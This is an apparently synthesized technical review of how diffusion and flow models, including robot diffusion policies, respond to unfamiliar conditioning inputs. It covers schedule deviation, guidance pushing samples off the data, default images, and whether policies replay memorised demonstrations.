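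Schedule Deviation compares a model with its own outputs, so it does not measure fidelity, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, or adherence. In the two-output example at c = 2, the model always generates 3 and its denoiser always returns 3, so the deviation is zero even though 3 is far from the data. A low value therefore does not show that samples are near the data, though a high value is evidence against the mixture model, which has zero deviation by construction.

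### Tests on digits, clothing, mazes and faces

For handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Pfrommer and colleagues conditioned the model on an image's position on a two-dimensional map, as a stand-in for text embeddings. They built the map from the training images with t-SNE, a method that places similar images close together. The map has sparse areas between clusters, so conditions sampled evenly across it include familiar and unfamiliar ones.

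In the maze data, the condition was a starting point and the output was a 64-point path to the centre. Shorter paths were more probable, but when two routes from the same start had nearly the same length, both appeared often in training. Choosing between them is much like choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or right.

The standard image network had 5.9 million parameters, and further digit models had 13.3, 23.5 and 36.8 million. The digit training sets contained 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 images. Larger networks had slightly lower Schedule Deviation, with diminishing returns, but more data sometimes increased it. The deviation also varied widely between classes that were equally common in training and was often substantial where training data were dense, so it is not a reliable sign that a condition is unfamiliar.

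Pfrommer and colleagues also measured the gap between DDPM and DDIM outputs at each condition. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one batch of samples must move to match the other. On digits, clothing and mazes, the gap was larger at conditions with higher Schedule Deviation, and maps of the two quantities had similar shapes. The theory predicts this pattern if the samplers disagree because the model is not a true denoiser.

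Varied outputs could explain some of this agreement. Each batch contained 128 samples, and even two batches from the same distribution have a positive earth mover's distance, which grows as the distribution becomes more varied. The estimate of Schedule Deviation may have a similar bias. It uses 128 generated outputs to approximate the ideal denoiser, and at low noise a fresh sample may be far from all of them, so even a perfect denoiser would appear to deviate. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that accurate estimates at low noise can require many samples. Comparing two batches from the same sampler would show how much of the earth mover's distance comes from sampling alone.

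Results on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, were weaker. Models trained on 50,000 to 160,000 images generated 64 × 64 pixel faces, conditioned on a position on a t-SNE map of 40 attributes such as smiling or youth. Schedule Deviation again changed little with the amount of data, but it did not correlate with the gap between samplers. Pfrommer and colleagues had to omit one of the two terms in their estimate because of memory limits. They also suggest that the faces covered the map more evenly than the digits did, which left less variation to explain. They call the experiment somewhat inconclusive, so the link between Schedule Deviation and sampler disagreement is established only for small images and maze paths.

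### A direct comparison with the smooth solution

High Schedule Deviation shows that a network is not a perfect denoiser, but self-guidance is only one possible cause. Pfrommer and colleagues tested self-guidance more directly by training a small network on toy data, with outputs near −1 at c = 0 and an even mix of outputs near 0 and 1 at c = 1. They compared the network with the blend (1 − c) · v*(c = 0) + c · v*(c = 1) for conditions between 0 and 1. The two generated similar outputs and had similar patterns of Schedule Deviation, which was almost zero at the training conditions and higher between them.

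The blend predicts a clear departure from the training data here. Suppose for simplicity that the outputs have no spread. At low noise, the denoiser for c = 1 returns 0 if the sample is below 0.5 and 1 if it is above. At c = 0.5, the blend therefore moves samples below 0.5 toward −0.5 and samples above 0.5 toward 0. Samples moving toward 0 cross 0.5 on the way and then move toward −0.5, so every sample ends at −0.5, which is not a training output. Samples can end at two different values only above c = 0.75. At c = 0.9, they end at −0.1 or 0.8. In the experiment, the training outputs had a standard deviation of 0.1, which blurs this pattern.

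In a second version of the experiment, the conditions were spread around 0 and 1 instead of taking exactly those values. Pfrommer and colleagues compared this network with a different blend, whose weights were proportional to (1 + 16d²)^(−3/2), where d is the distance from c to 0 or 1. Theorem 3 inspired this formula but does not imply it exactly. For c between 0 and 1, the network again behaved much like the blend.

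These comparisons are the best evidence that networks use self-guidance to extend what they learned, but they cover only the gap between two training conditions. Outside that gap, the two formulas make very different predictions. For the simpler pair of outputs, −1 at c = 0 and +1 at c = 1, the linear blend gives 3 at c = 2 and grows without limit as c increases. The distance-based blend gives 0.76 at c = 2 and then drifts back towards 0, the average of the two outputs, because its two weights become equal. Both blends are smooth, but only the distance-based one stays within the range of the training outputs.

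The encoder may also limit how far a condition can move. For example, the spatial softmax in Diffusion Policy keeps each feature bounded, while c in the toy experiment can grow without limit. The toy experiment also does not cover unfamiliar combinations of features, because its condition is a single number.

### Does smoothness keep the path orderly?

In *Diverging Flows*, an earlier version of their paper on silent extrapolation, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) argue that smoothness makes flow models produce orderly sampling paths even for invalid conditions. A later version states the argument as Proposition 4.1. The proposition uses the transport energy excess, E(c), which is the average squared difference between the model's velocity and the direction u of the straight line from noise to a training output. Ordinary flow matching trains the model to minimise this difference.

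The proposition assumes that the velocity changes by at most K per unit change in the condition and that its length never exceeds M. For a familiar condition c and an unfamiliar one c̃, it then follows that

|E(c̃) − E(c)| ≤ 2K(M + ‖u‖) · ‖c̃ − c‖

In the proof, the difference between two squared lengths becomes a product of two factors. One is the change in velocity, which is at most K times the distance between the conditions, and the other is at most 2(M + ‖u‖). If training has made E(c) small, E must also be small at conditions very close to c. Tsakonas and colleagues add that K should be small because networks tend to learn slowly varying functions, though the proposition does not prove this.

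The bound weakens with distance. Since no velocity is longer than M, E never exceeds (M + ‖u‖)². When E(c) is zero, the proposition's bound is no tighter than this limit once the distance reaches (M + ‖u‖)/(2K). If K, M and ‖u‖ all equal 1, that distance is 1. The argument may therefore apply to a slight change in lighting, but it gives no useful guarantee for a photograph of a cat shown to a robot trained on cups, unless the encoder happens to place the cat close to the cups.

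E(c) is also not always close to zero for familiar conditions. If a condition has several possible outputs, the training lines to those outputs cross, so even the best velocity field has some error. Tsakonas and colleagues acknowledge that valid paths have some curvature.

Even a perfectly straight path can lead to an implausible output. In the two-output example at c = 2, the flow starts at a noise sample z and moves towards 3 at the constant velocity 3 − z, ending far from both training outputs. The energy excess would detect this because it compares the velocity with a line to a training output, but it requires the correct output, which is unknown at run time. Tsakonas and colleagues therefore score a path by how far it deviates from the straight line between its own start and end. The path to 3 scores zero, the best possible score.

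Their experiments suggest that paths stay orderly further out than the bound can explain. They trained standard flow models on conditions along a two-dimensional spiral, then tested points elsewhere in the surrounding square. They measured how well the straightness score separates valid from invalid conditions using AUROC, the probability that a random invalid condition scores higher than a random valid one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.594 in a task where the model predicted the next ten points along the spiral from the current one. It was 0.495 in a task where the model generated points on the spiral and every valid condition had approximately the same output distribution.

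The near-chance result in the generation task also fits self-guidance. If the velocity fields for all familiar conditions are the same, any blend whose weights add up to 1 gives that same field, so an unfamiliar condition would produce ordinary paths and samples. In the prediction task, each position on the spiral has its own continuation, so the fields differ. Paths there can be nearly straight whether the predictions are plausible or far from the spiral, and the straightness score cannot distinguish the two cases.

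## When does a diffusion model ignore an unfamiliar input?

If a denoiser's estimates stop depending on the condition, its samples follow the marginal distribution. A few samples may look the same if the model instead returns a fixed fallback for every unfamiliar input, or responds to a familiar feature that the encoder wrongly detected. The difference matters because guidance can make samples worse when the condition has a spurious effect, but changes nothing when the condition has no effect.

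### Telling the three behaviours apart

The basic test compares three batches of samples. The first uses the unfamiliar condition, and the second uses an empty condition, an input that many models learn to treat as "no condition given". In the third, the shuffled batch, each sample gets a condition drawn at random from the training set. If the model is accurate on familiar conditions, the shuffled batch follows the marginal distribution p(x), which is the average of p(x | c) over the training conditions. The shuffled batch can therefore replace the empty-condition batch for models that have no empty condition.

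| Behaviour | Effect of new starting noise | Effect of swapping in an unrelated unfamiliar input | Match with the empty and shuffled batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling from the marginal | Outputs vary as widely as the training data | None | Yes |
| One fixed fallback | Almost none | None | No, far less varied |
| Misread feature | Outputs vary as they would for that feature | Outputs change unless the new input shares the feature | No |

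With a deterministic sampler, a model that ignores the condition turns the same starting noise into the same output every time. An experimenter who never changes the random seed could therefore mistake marginal sampling for a fixed fallback. But reusing the noise helps to check whether the condition has any effect, since even a small effect shows up as a difference between outputs generated from the same noise under different conditions.

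A robot that makes the same grasp in front of any photograph may be ignoring its camera or responding to something the photographs share. The same ambiguity arises if a molecular model still places a drug in a binding site after researchers have destroyed the site. To confirm that the model is misreading a feature, the experimenter has to remove the suspected feature from the input and check whether the output changes.

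Shuffling the conditions also tests fidelity when correct answers exist. If outputs match their own conditions no better than they match other conditions, the condition isn't helping, even if it strongly affects the output.

### Regression networks often revert to a constant

The best evidence that networks stop responding to unfamiliar inputs comes from deterministic predictors. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compares networks' predictions with the best constant prediction, which is the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when used for every input. With squared error, this constant is the mean of the training outputs, and for a classifier it is the frequency of each label in the training data.

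They used eight image and text datasets, with test data that included blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the test data from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant. This held for three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers. One of the losses makes the network predict a variance as well as a mean, and the predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking towards zero.

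The review data probably overstate the effect, because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so these predictions would be closer to the constant even without the effect.

The proposed mechanism is that an unfamiliar input's features shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a fixed bias. In trained networks, the weights respond mainly to a few directions that are common among training features. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the product is smaller. The shrinkage grows over successive layers until the output depends mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues computed what the last layers return with no incoming signal, and the result was close to the best constant. They saw the same pattern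 in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

The theory covers a simplified class of networks and explains why the weights favour few directions. In these networks, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it approximates the best constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

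Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits altered by an adversarial attack produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurry. But when they contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, its estimates rose with the noise instead of reverting. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it was misreading the noise rather than ignoring the input.

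Later work gives less reason to expect predictable behaviour. In experiments, *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) found that networks tend to behave unpredictably on inputs with zero probability under the training distribution. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both patterns occur and that the architecture determines which one does. Some networks continue their last linear trend and diverge, while bounded outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs make a constant output more likely. The paper argues that a constant output is more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible value raises less suspicion than one that is visibly diverging.

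### What reversion would mean for a denoiser

Kang and colleagues tested classifiers and regression networks, so extending their result to diffusion models is an inference. A denoiser also takes the noisy sample and the noise level as input, and these remain usable when the condition is unfamiliar. The best denoiser that ignores only the condition is the unconditional denoiser E[x₀ | x], which minimises E‖D(x, σ) − x₀‖². Sampling with it gives the marginal distribution, whereas a regression network that ignores its input returns the overall mean.

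In the earlier obstacle example, a diffusion model would pick a side at random and avoid the collision that regression causes. But if the condition determines which side is correct, the model would be wrong half the time.

This would be another reason to expect manifold adherence, but it requires more than shrinking features, because the denoiser still receives a default vector and may not respond to it as an unconditional denoiser would. In a FiLM layer, for example, the scale and shift would fall back to their biases. These might represent an average condition, and denoising under an average condition is different from averaging the denoiser's output over conditions. In the earlier example of the smoothest model, the average condition is c = 0.5, where the output is always 0, so the model would fall back to a fixed output that lies off the data.

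Diffusion Policy pools image features with a spatial softmax. If an unfamiliar image produced a flat feature map, the pooled feature would be the centre of the frame, and the denoiser would receive no indication that this position is meaningless.

### Condition dropout and guidance

Many models learn the marginal distribution explicitly. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) train a single network as both a conditional and an unconditional denoiser by replacing the condition with an empty one, ∅, in a random fraction of training steps. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, dropping the condition 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% was worse.

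Condition dropout trains the network to respond to ∅, the null condition, but not to treat an unfamiliar photograph the same way. This is because ∅ is a specific input, and the photograph's features may be far from it.

The main purpose of the empty condition is to allow guidance during sampling. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, with and without the condition, and Ho and Salimans combine the two estimates:

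ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − w · ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅)

Here w is the guidance strength, and w = 0 gives ordinary sampling. The same combination applies to the denoiser's clean estimates:

D̃ = D(x, σ, c) + w · [D(x, σ, c) − D(x, σ, ∅)]

Guidance multiplies the difference between the conditional and unconditional estimates by 1 + w, whether or not that difference is meaningful. If the two estimates agree, changing the guidance strength w has no effect.

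In the two-output example, suppose that −1 and +1 are equally common in training and that the unconditional denoiser is accurate. The table gives the final outputs of a deterministic sampler for three possible effects of an unfamiliar condition.

| Effect of the unfamiliar condition | Outputs with w = 0 | Outputs with w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 or +1, equally often | −1 or +1, equally often |
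| Gives +1 a weight of 0.6, for no good reason | +1 in 60% of draws | +1 in about 88% of draws |
| Adds 0.1 to every estimate | −0.9 or 1.1 | −0.5 or 1.5 |

In the second case, the conditional estimate at very high noise is 0.2 and the unconditional estimate is 0, so guidance raises the estimate to 1. This amplifies a slight error in interpreting the input, but the samples still end on the data because both denoisers return the nearest training output at low noise and the difference between their estimates vanishes. In the third case, the error persists at low noise, and guidance moves the samples five times as far from the data as they would be without it.

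### Guidance can push samples off the data

Strong guidance has side effects even with familiar conditions. Ho and Salimans measured these on ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, and the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier labels confidently. FID improved from 1.80 without guidance to 1.55 at a strength of 0.1, but worsened to 26.2 at a strength of 4. The Inception score rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at a strength of 4. Strongly guided images were less varied and had saturated colours.

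FID also worsens when samples lose variety, so these numbers alone don't show that the samples moved outside the data distribution. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) gives more direct evidence from a text-to-image model that generates images in a compressed latent space. As guidance increased, the latent vectors became longer and the images more saturated, often with distortion. *TCFG* (2025) attributes departures from the data distribution to misalignment between the conditional and unconditional scores.

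A sample's departure from the training distribution can also grow during sampling. In *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) explain that an added guidance term can push a noisy sample into a region that the denoiser rarely saw during training. The denoiser's estimates are unreliable there, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. They show this with a mixture of two Gaussians, where a constant outside push at every step leaves the final samples far from the original distribution. An unfamiliar condition with strong guidance could cause the same problem, since the noisy sample would become unfamiliar too.

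*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and found only two that reported measures sensitive to leaving the data manifold. One standard measure counts an image as a success whenever a classifier gives it the intended label, even if the image is an artifact that fools the classifier.

Hayes (2026) directly tests guidance on unfamiliar conditions in *Off-manifold robustness in synthesizer inversion with joint distribution flow matching*. The models receive a sound and generate settings for a music synthesizer that should reproduce it. Hayes trained the baseline, a flow model with a separate audio encoder, only on sounds made by the synthesizer, then tested it on 10,000 real recordings.

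For the Surge XT synthesizer, the baseline's spectral error was 10.4 on synthesized sounds and 15.5 on real ones. Guidance modestly reduced the error on synthesized sounds, but on real recordings the error grew steadily with guidance strength. For a second synthesizer, Dexed, guidance made almost no difference on real recordings. Hayes interprets this as guidance amplifying predictions that were already biased.

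Guidance had an effect on Surge XT, so the model was not ignoring the recording completely. Adding noise to the recordings slightly improved the baseline, which Hayes takes as a sign that the baseline was too sensitive to fine detail. The flat Dexed curve is harder to interpret, because useful and harmful effects of guidance might cancel out. These errors concern fidelity, not adherence, because any settings the model outputs still produce a sound that the synthesizer can make.

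Guidance helped the other models on real recordings. One of them had also trained only on clean synthesized sounds, but it processed audio and settings together in a single network instead of using a separate encoder. So the harm from guidance depends both on how the model processes the condition and on how unfamiliar the condition is.

### Rare and meaningless prompts

Nonsense words can test whether a text-to-image model ignores unfamiliar input. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) reported that the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" tended to produce birds, even inside longer prompts, which suggests that the model misread the phrase rather than ignoring it. A nonword's embedding may also fall between those of familiar concepts. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) reported that Stable Diffusion sometimes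 draws a calf in a cave when it receives the midpoint between the text embeddings of "calf" and "cave".

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) describes fallback-like behavior in Midjourney, a commercial image generator with undisclosed training data. The researchers wrote 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to recognize, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Among the 520 resulting images, they identified ten "default images", such as a woman with a bird on her head, that recurred across unrelated prompts.

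However, all 130 prompts used the same random seed. When Simonen and colleagues changed the seed, the same prompt produced different default images that shared only some motifs. This is evidence against a single fixed fallback and is consistent with sampling from a distribution. The distribution seems narrow, with many portraits, birds and plants, but guidance or Midjourney's own tuning could have narrowed it. Generating images from an empty prompt with many seeds would help distinguish marginal sampling from a narrower set of fallbacks.

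Simonen and colleagues also searched 757,728 images that users generated from short prompts. They grouped similar images and kept the groups whose prompts had little in common, which left 4,715 groups containing about 4.8% of the images. None of the ten default images from the first experiment turned up, probably because most users had random seeds. They warn that the 4.8% isn't an estimate of how often Midjourney ignores prompts, because they selected short prompts and the result depends on their similarity thresholds. Some groups may also be false positives. Fewer than half of the prompts were in English, and the language model that compared them was trained mainly on English, so it may have rated a word and its translation as unrelated.

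In longer prompts, Midjourney often drew what the familiar words described and left out the unknown ones. These omissions can be hard to notice. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 survey participants a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, alongside an image generated from the same prompt with "raven" replaced by the nonsense word "Greagoft". Participants rated their satisfaction with the image at 4.9 out of 7 on average, about the same as the 4.6 for a different image whose prompt was unaltered. When a nonsense word replaced "leaves and flowers" in another prompt, the mismatch was more obvious and the average rating was only 2.6.

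## What do robot policies do when shown unfamiliar images?

In the best-documented case, a diffusion policy that sees an unfamiliar image replays one of its training movements almost exactly. The evidence comes mainly from one cup-grasping task with 30 demonstrations. Researchers disagree about whether diffusion policies generally work like lookup tables, because a retrieval method fails on a task that needs more precision and at least one large pretrained policy blends movements as well as replaying them.

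### From camera images to movements

A diffusion policy repeatedly turns camera features into a short sequence of actions. In the original design by Chi and colleagues, each sequence contains 16 actions, and the robot carries out eight of them before taking new images and generating the next sequence. The condition therefore changes several times during one grasp, so the policy can react to a moving cup even if every sequence it generates is copied from the training data.

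Chi et al. found that diffusion policies outperformed existing methods across 15 simulated and real tasks. He et al. consider this success puzzling because the policies typically learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations but have over 100 million parameters. Practitioners also keep training them after the error on held-out data starts to rise, which is normally a sign of overfitting. He et al. suggest that overfitting helps because the policy only has to match images and replay movements.

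### The cup-grasping tests

The experiment used 30 demonstrations, recorded by tracking a person's hand and making a robot arm copy its movements. The cup positions were evenly spaced across the workspace, except for an empty square in the middle. Each position had only one demonstration, so the data never included two ways to grasp a cup in the same place. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist.

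The trained policy grasped the cup at all 30 positions. The researchers then ran four kinds of test and described what they would expect from a policy that had learned to generalise.

| Test | What changes | Expected from a policy that generalises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between positions | The cup stands between trained positions | A blend of the neighbouring grasps |
| Through the gap | The cup moves slowly across the empty square | Some blending, with worse grasps in the middle |
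| Out of view | The cup moves slowly out of the fixed camera's view | Grasps that get steadily worse |
| Distractors | The cup stays at a trained position, but there are new objects, different lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the fixed camera's view | Worse grasps, and erratic movements for the cat and dog |

They scored the movements with the similarity score introduced earlier, S = 1 − d/D, which is 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two nearest demonstrations.

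The scale is less clear for a cup at the centre of a square of four trained positions. The score depends on D, the distance between the nearest and second-nearest training movements. If we treat each movement as the point where the gripper closes, a perfect average of the four grasps scores 0.29 when D is the side of the square and 0.5 when D is the diagonal, both still far from 1.

In every test, the policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence and showed none of the expected behaviours. When the cup stood between trained positions, the policy's movement closely matched one of the four surrounding demonstrations. With distractors, the score for the nearest training sequence stayed close to 1, while the score for the second-nearest was close to 0.

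This result fits the mixture model from the earlier sections better than it fits self-guidance with the smoothest possible response. Each trained position had only one output, so that form of self-guidance would blend two grasps when the cup was halfway between their positions. The mixture model would return one grasp or the other, as the policy did.

However, a test with images cannot show whether the encoder or the denoiser determines which stored movement the policy produces. An experimenter could check by feeding the denoiser a series of feature vectors that change gradually from those of one training image to those of another. If the output switched suddenly from one grasp to the other, that would mean the denoiser itself was selecting a stored movement.

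### Fallback or correct retrieval?

In the distractor tests, almost all the close matches were to a single training sequence. He et al. conclude that the policy seems to revert to one or two fallback sequences when an image is unfamiliar. If so, the policy is not sampling from the marginal distribution, which would spread its outputs across all 30 sequences.

But if the cup stood in the same place throughout the tests, the sequence that kept recurring may have been the correct one. The cup stayed at a trained position, so there was still a correct grasp even when the fixed camera's input was a picture of a cat. The cat and dog pictures replaced only that camera's view, so the wrist camera could still provide useful information. In five of the seven distractor tests that He and colleagues list, the policy did match the correct training sequence.

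To help settle this, researchers could move the cup between several trained positions while keeping the cat picture in place. A policy that was still using its wrist camera would follow the cup, whereas a true fallback would be the same wherever the cup was. Replacing both camera views would show what the policy does without any useful image.

In the other two distractor tests, which He and colleagues describe as more severe shifts, the policy matched the wrong training sequence. The similarity score cannot detect this failure because it measures only recall.

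### Why small datasets might lead to replay

He and colleagues also studied memorisation in a toy experiment. They trained diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star, varying the network size and the number of training points.

| Network | Small dataset | Large dataset (100,000 points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Erratic points | A hexagon instead of a star |
| Large (about 9.5 million parameters) | Copies of the training points | The full star |

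The paper compares diffusion policies to the large network with little data, and large image generators to the large network with plenty of data. In its first version, the small dataset had 20 points and the small network had about 146 parameters. A later workshop version by He and colleagues lists 3,000 points and about 400 parameters, and the overall pattern is the same. The 20-point version is easier to interpret, because 3,000 points would cover most of the outline, so copies of them would look much like new points.

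Memorisation wasn't complete even with little data. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ellipse, the large network filled in short stretches where the training points were close together but didn't bridge larger gaps. A robot policy might similarly blend demonstrated movements where demonstrations are dense and replay them where they are sparse. The toy models have no conditioning input, though, so they show which outputs a network learns to generate but not how an unfamiliar input affects which of them it produces.

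Work on image generators supports the comparison. *PAC-DP* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to improve generalisation in diffusion policies, cites evidence that memorisation increases with less data, larger networks and longer training. All three conditions apply to a typical diffusion policy, but the paper also says that researchers still understand little about memorisation in these policies.

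He et al. offer further evidence that overfitting is necessary. They held out a third of their data for validation and trained a policy on the rest. Validation loss was lowest around step 650, when the policy still reproduced even its training actions poorly. This shows that stopping at the lowest validation loss is too early, but not that the policy has to memorise, since a policy that generalised well might also need more training to become precise.

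Validation loss is also a poor guide to how well a robot performs. Pan and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps in flow policies for Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. With one architecture, increasing the number of steps from one to nine raised average success from 36% to 58%, while validation loss stayed at 0.053.

### Replacing the policy with a lookup table

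If a diffusion policy works as a lookup table, an actual lookup table should do the same job. He et al. built one, called the Action Lookup Table (ALT). It uses a pretrained ResNet-18 to turn the two camera images, and optionally the gripper's position and orientation, into a feature vector.

This encoder was trained by contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each example, moves their feature vectors closer together and pushes the vectors of other examples away. ALT then stores the feature vector of every training frame, along with the demonstration and the moment it came from. At run time, it finds the stored vector most similar to the current one and replays the actions that followed that frame. If the best match is too weak, it gives a warning instead.

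For comparison, He and colleagues tested a K-D tree, a search method that compares raw pixels. All three methods identified the correct training sequence in every familiar case.

| Method | Grasps completed at trained positions | Correct sequence in the seven distractor tests | Time per inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel search | 63.3% | 6 | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% | 5 | 2.65 s |
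| ALT, using images only | 100% | 5, with a warning in the other 2 | 0.009 s |

ALT was about 300 times faster than Diffusion Policy and took up 45.5 MB instead of 5.3 GB. Its results depend on carefully tuning the training length, the contrastive loss and the warning threshold. The table uses the more lenient of the two thresholds that He and colleagues report. Pixel search's low success rate shows that identifying the right demonstration isn't always enough to complete the grasp.

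ALT's results show that retrieval is enough for this task, but they don't show that Diffusion Policy uses it. The robot performed the full grasps at trained positions, where replaying the matching demonstration works. A policy that had learned to interpolate could also have succeeded every time. A test that distinguishes retrieval from interpolation would have the robot grasp cups far enough from every trained position that a replayed movement would miss.

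In the two distractor tests where Diffusion Policy matched the wrong sequence, ALT matched the correct one. If Diffusion Policy does retrieve stored movements, it must measure image similarity differently than ALT does. Researchers could test the retrieval hypothesis more directly by measuring distances between feature vectors in Diffusion Policy's own encoder. They could then check whether the nearest training image predicts which movement the policy replays, including when it replays the wrong one.

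### Retrieval fails on a harder task

Pan and colleagues tested the lookup hypothesis on Tool-Hang using VINN, an existing retrieval method. Their version finds the five training states closest to the current one and averages the actions that followed them, giving closer states more weight. They tried it with action sequences of different lengths.

| Actions per sequence | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
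| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 32 | 2% |

Flow policies on the same task had average success rates of 58% to 76%, depending on the architecture. Even the weakest regression policy, at 18%, did better than retrieval. Pan and colleagues conclude that a lookup table cannot explain the success of generative policies on tasks that need high precision and more contact, though it might explain their success on simpler tasks such as picking up a can.

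That exception is uncertain too, because Mishra and Manchester's closed-form policy did far worse than a trained diffusion policy at picking up a can. Simple retrieval can therefore fail even on an easy task if the object's position varies enough.

But neither result rules out He and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, in which the policy replays a single sequence. VINN averages actions from five neighbours, and an average of several insertion movements may miss even if each original would have worked. Pan and colleagues also searched for neighbours using the simulator's state variables, which may be a worse guide to similarity than learned features. A closer test would run ALT on Tool-Hang, replaying one sequence at a time and choosing each with features trained for that task.

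According to He and colleagues, a policy's outputs vary because of slight randomness in which training sequence it retrieves. If different noise often led to very different sequences, averaging the outputs should cause many failures. But when Pan and colleagues replaced each action with the mean of 64 samples for the same observation, success fell only from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang and from 97% to 95% when pushing a T-shaped block. Noise therefore seems to have little effect on which movement these policies choose, at least in the situations they encounter during ordinary test runs.

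### Larger datasets and pretrained policies

He and colleagues expect that diffusion policies may begin to generalise across movements as their datasets grow, though they thought this was still out of reach in 2025. They also warn in the workshop version that ALT probably won't scale well to large datasets. That version adds two simulated benchmarks, and their conference slides show that the policies' movements also resemble training movements on simulated tasks with familiar inputs. The tests with unfamiliar images all used a real robot and a small dataset.

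A revised paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three kinds of policy trained on the same data. Diffusion Policy again replayed training actions when shown unfamiliar images. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which also outputs short action sequences but does not generate them by denoising, interpolated between training movements and performed poorly on unfamiliar images. Because both policies had the same training data, the small dataset alone cannot explain why Diffusion Policy replays training actions. The two also differ in architecture, so comparing diffusion with regression needs tighter controls.

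The third policy was GR00T, a vision-language-action model. Such models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and are usually pretrained on large datasets. According to the paper's abstract, GR00T interpolated and remained robust on unfamiliar images. In their slides, He and colleagues more cautiously describe a mix of interpolation and memorisation.

GR00T generates its actions with flow matching, so generating actions from noise does not by itself force a policy to replay its training data. He et al. attribute GR00T's behavior to its pretraining, but the model's size and architecture may also contribute. Testing the same network without pretraining would help separate these explanations.

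Success rates on standard benchmarks are a poor guide to how much these models have memorised. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, another vision-language-action model that uses flow matching, on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks. It succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four groups of tasks they report, and 81.6% on the fourth. But *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set rather than understanding of the instructions.

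This claim is broader than the one about cup grasping. A model could memorise one task for each familiar scene, regardless of the instruction, and still adjust its movements to the object's position instead of replaying a stored movement.

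## Do diffusion models stay closer to the data than deterministic predictors?

In robot control, diffusion models stayed modestly closer to the data than deterministic predictors on the one precise task where Pan and colleagues measured this. Random sampling doesn't seem to be the cause, because a two-step regression policy with no randomness at run time has part of the same advantage. In speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings, diffusion models recently lost more accuracy than a deterministic predictor when the noise was louder than in training.

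### The same network trained both ways

Pan and colleagues trained each network as both a flow policy and a regression policy. The three main architectures, each with about 20 million parameters, were the convolutional network and the transformer from Diffusion Policy, and a diffusion transformer (DiT) designed for robot control. Across the 28 benchmarks, the policies' inputs included simulator states, camera images, point clouds and written instructions.

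The two kinds of policy performed about equally well on most tasks. The table gives average success on five tasks where the policy reads the simulator's state, averaged here over the three architectures.

| Task | Flow | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a can | 99% | 98% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) | 93% | 87% |
| Four kitchen subtasks in a row | 96% | 90% |
| Transport, a long task that needs coordination | 69% | 50% |
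| Tool-Hang, a precise insertion | 66% | 46% |

The large gaps between flow and regression are on Transport and Tool-Hang, and even these depend on the network. On Tool-Hang, flow leads by 36 points with the DiT but by 6 with the convolutional network. When the policy takes images as input instead of states, Diffusion Policy's transformer does better on Transport as a regression policy (87%) than as a flow policy (77%). Regression can also outperform flow when the networks are small.

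Small differences are not reliable here. Regression with the convolutional network on Tool-Hang averages from 46% to 64% in different parts of the paper, although the set-up is nominally the same.

Some of regression's disadvantage comes from the squared-error loss, at least with some networks. Squared error trains a network to return the mean of the possible outputs, while absolute error trains it to return the median. In the earlier example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the median is −1, which is a real output. Switching to absolute error raised regression with the DiT from 37% to 65% on Tool-Hang, compared with 75% for flow with squared error. The switch helped Diffusion Policy's transformer less and made the convolutional network slightly worse.

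### Removing conflicting demonstrations

Flow models might have an advantage because human demonstrators sometimes respond differently to the same situation. To test this, Pan and colleagues trained a flow policy on the human demonstrations and ran it from new starting positions, with its initial noise fixed at zero so that it always gave the same action for the same observation. They then trained new flow and regression policies on its successful attempts.

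When deterministic demonstrations replaced the original ones, flow's success rate fell from 78% to 72% and regression's rose from 58% to 64%. Pan and colleagues emphasise that a gap remains, so conflicting actions can't be the whole explanation. But the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, more than the "slight" narrowing they describe.

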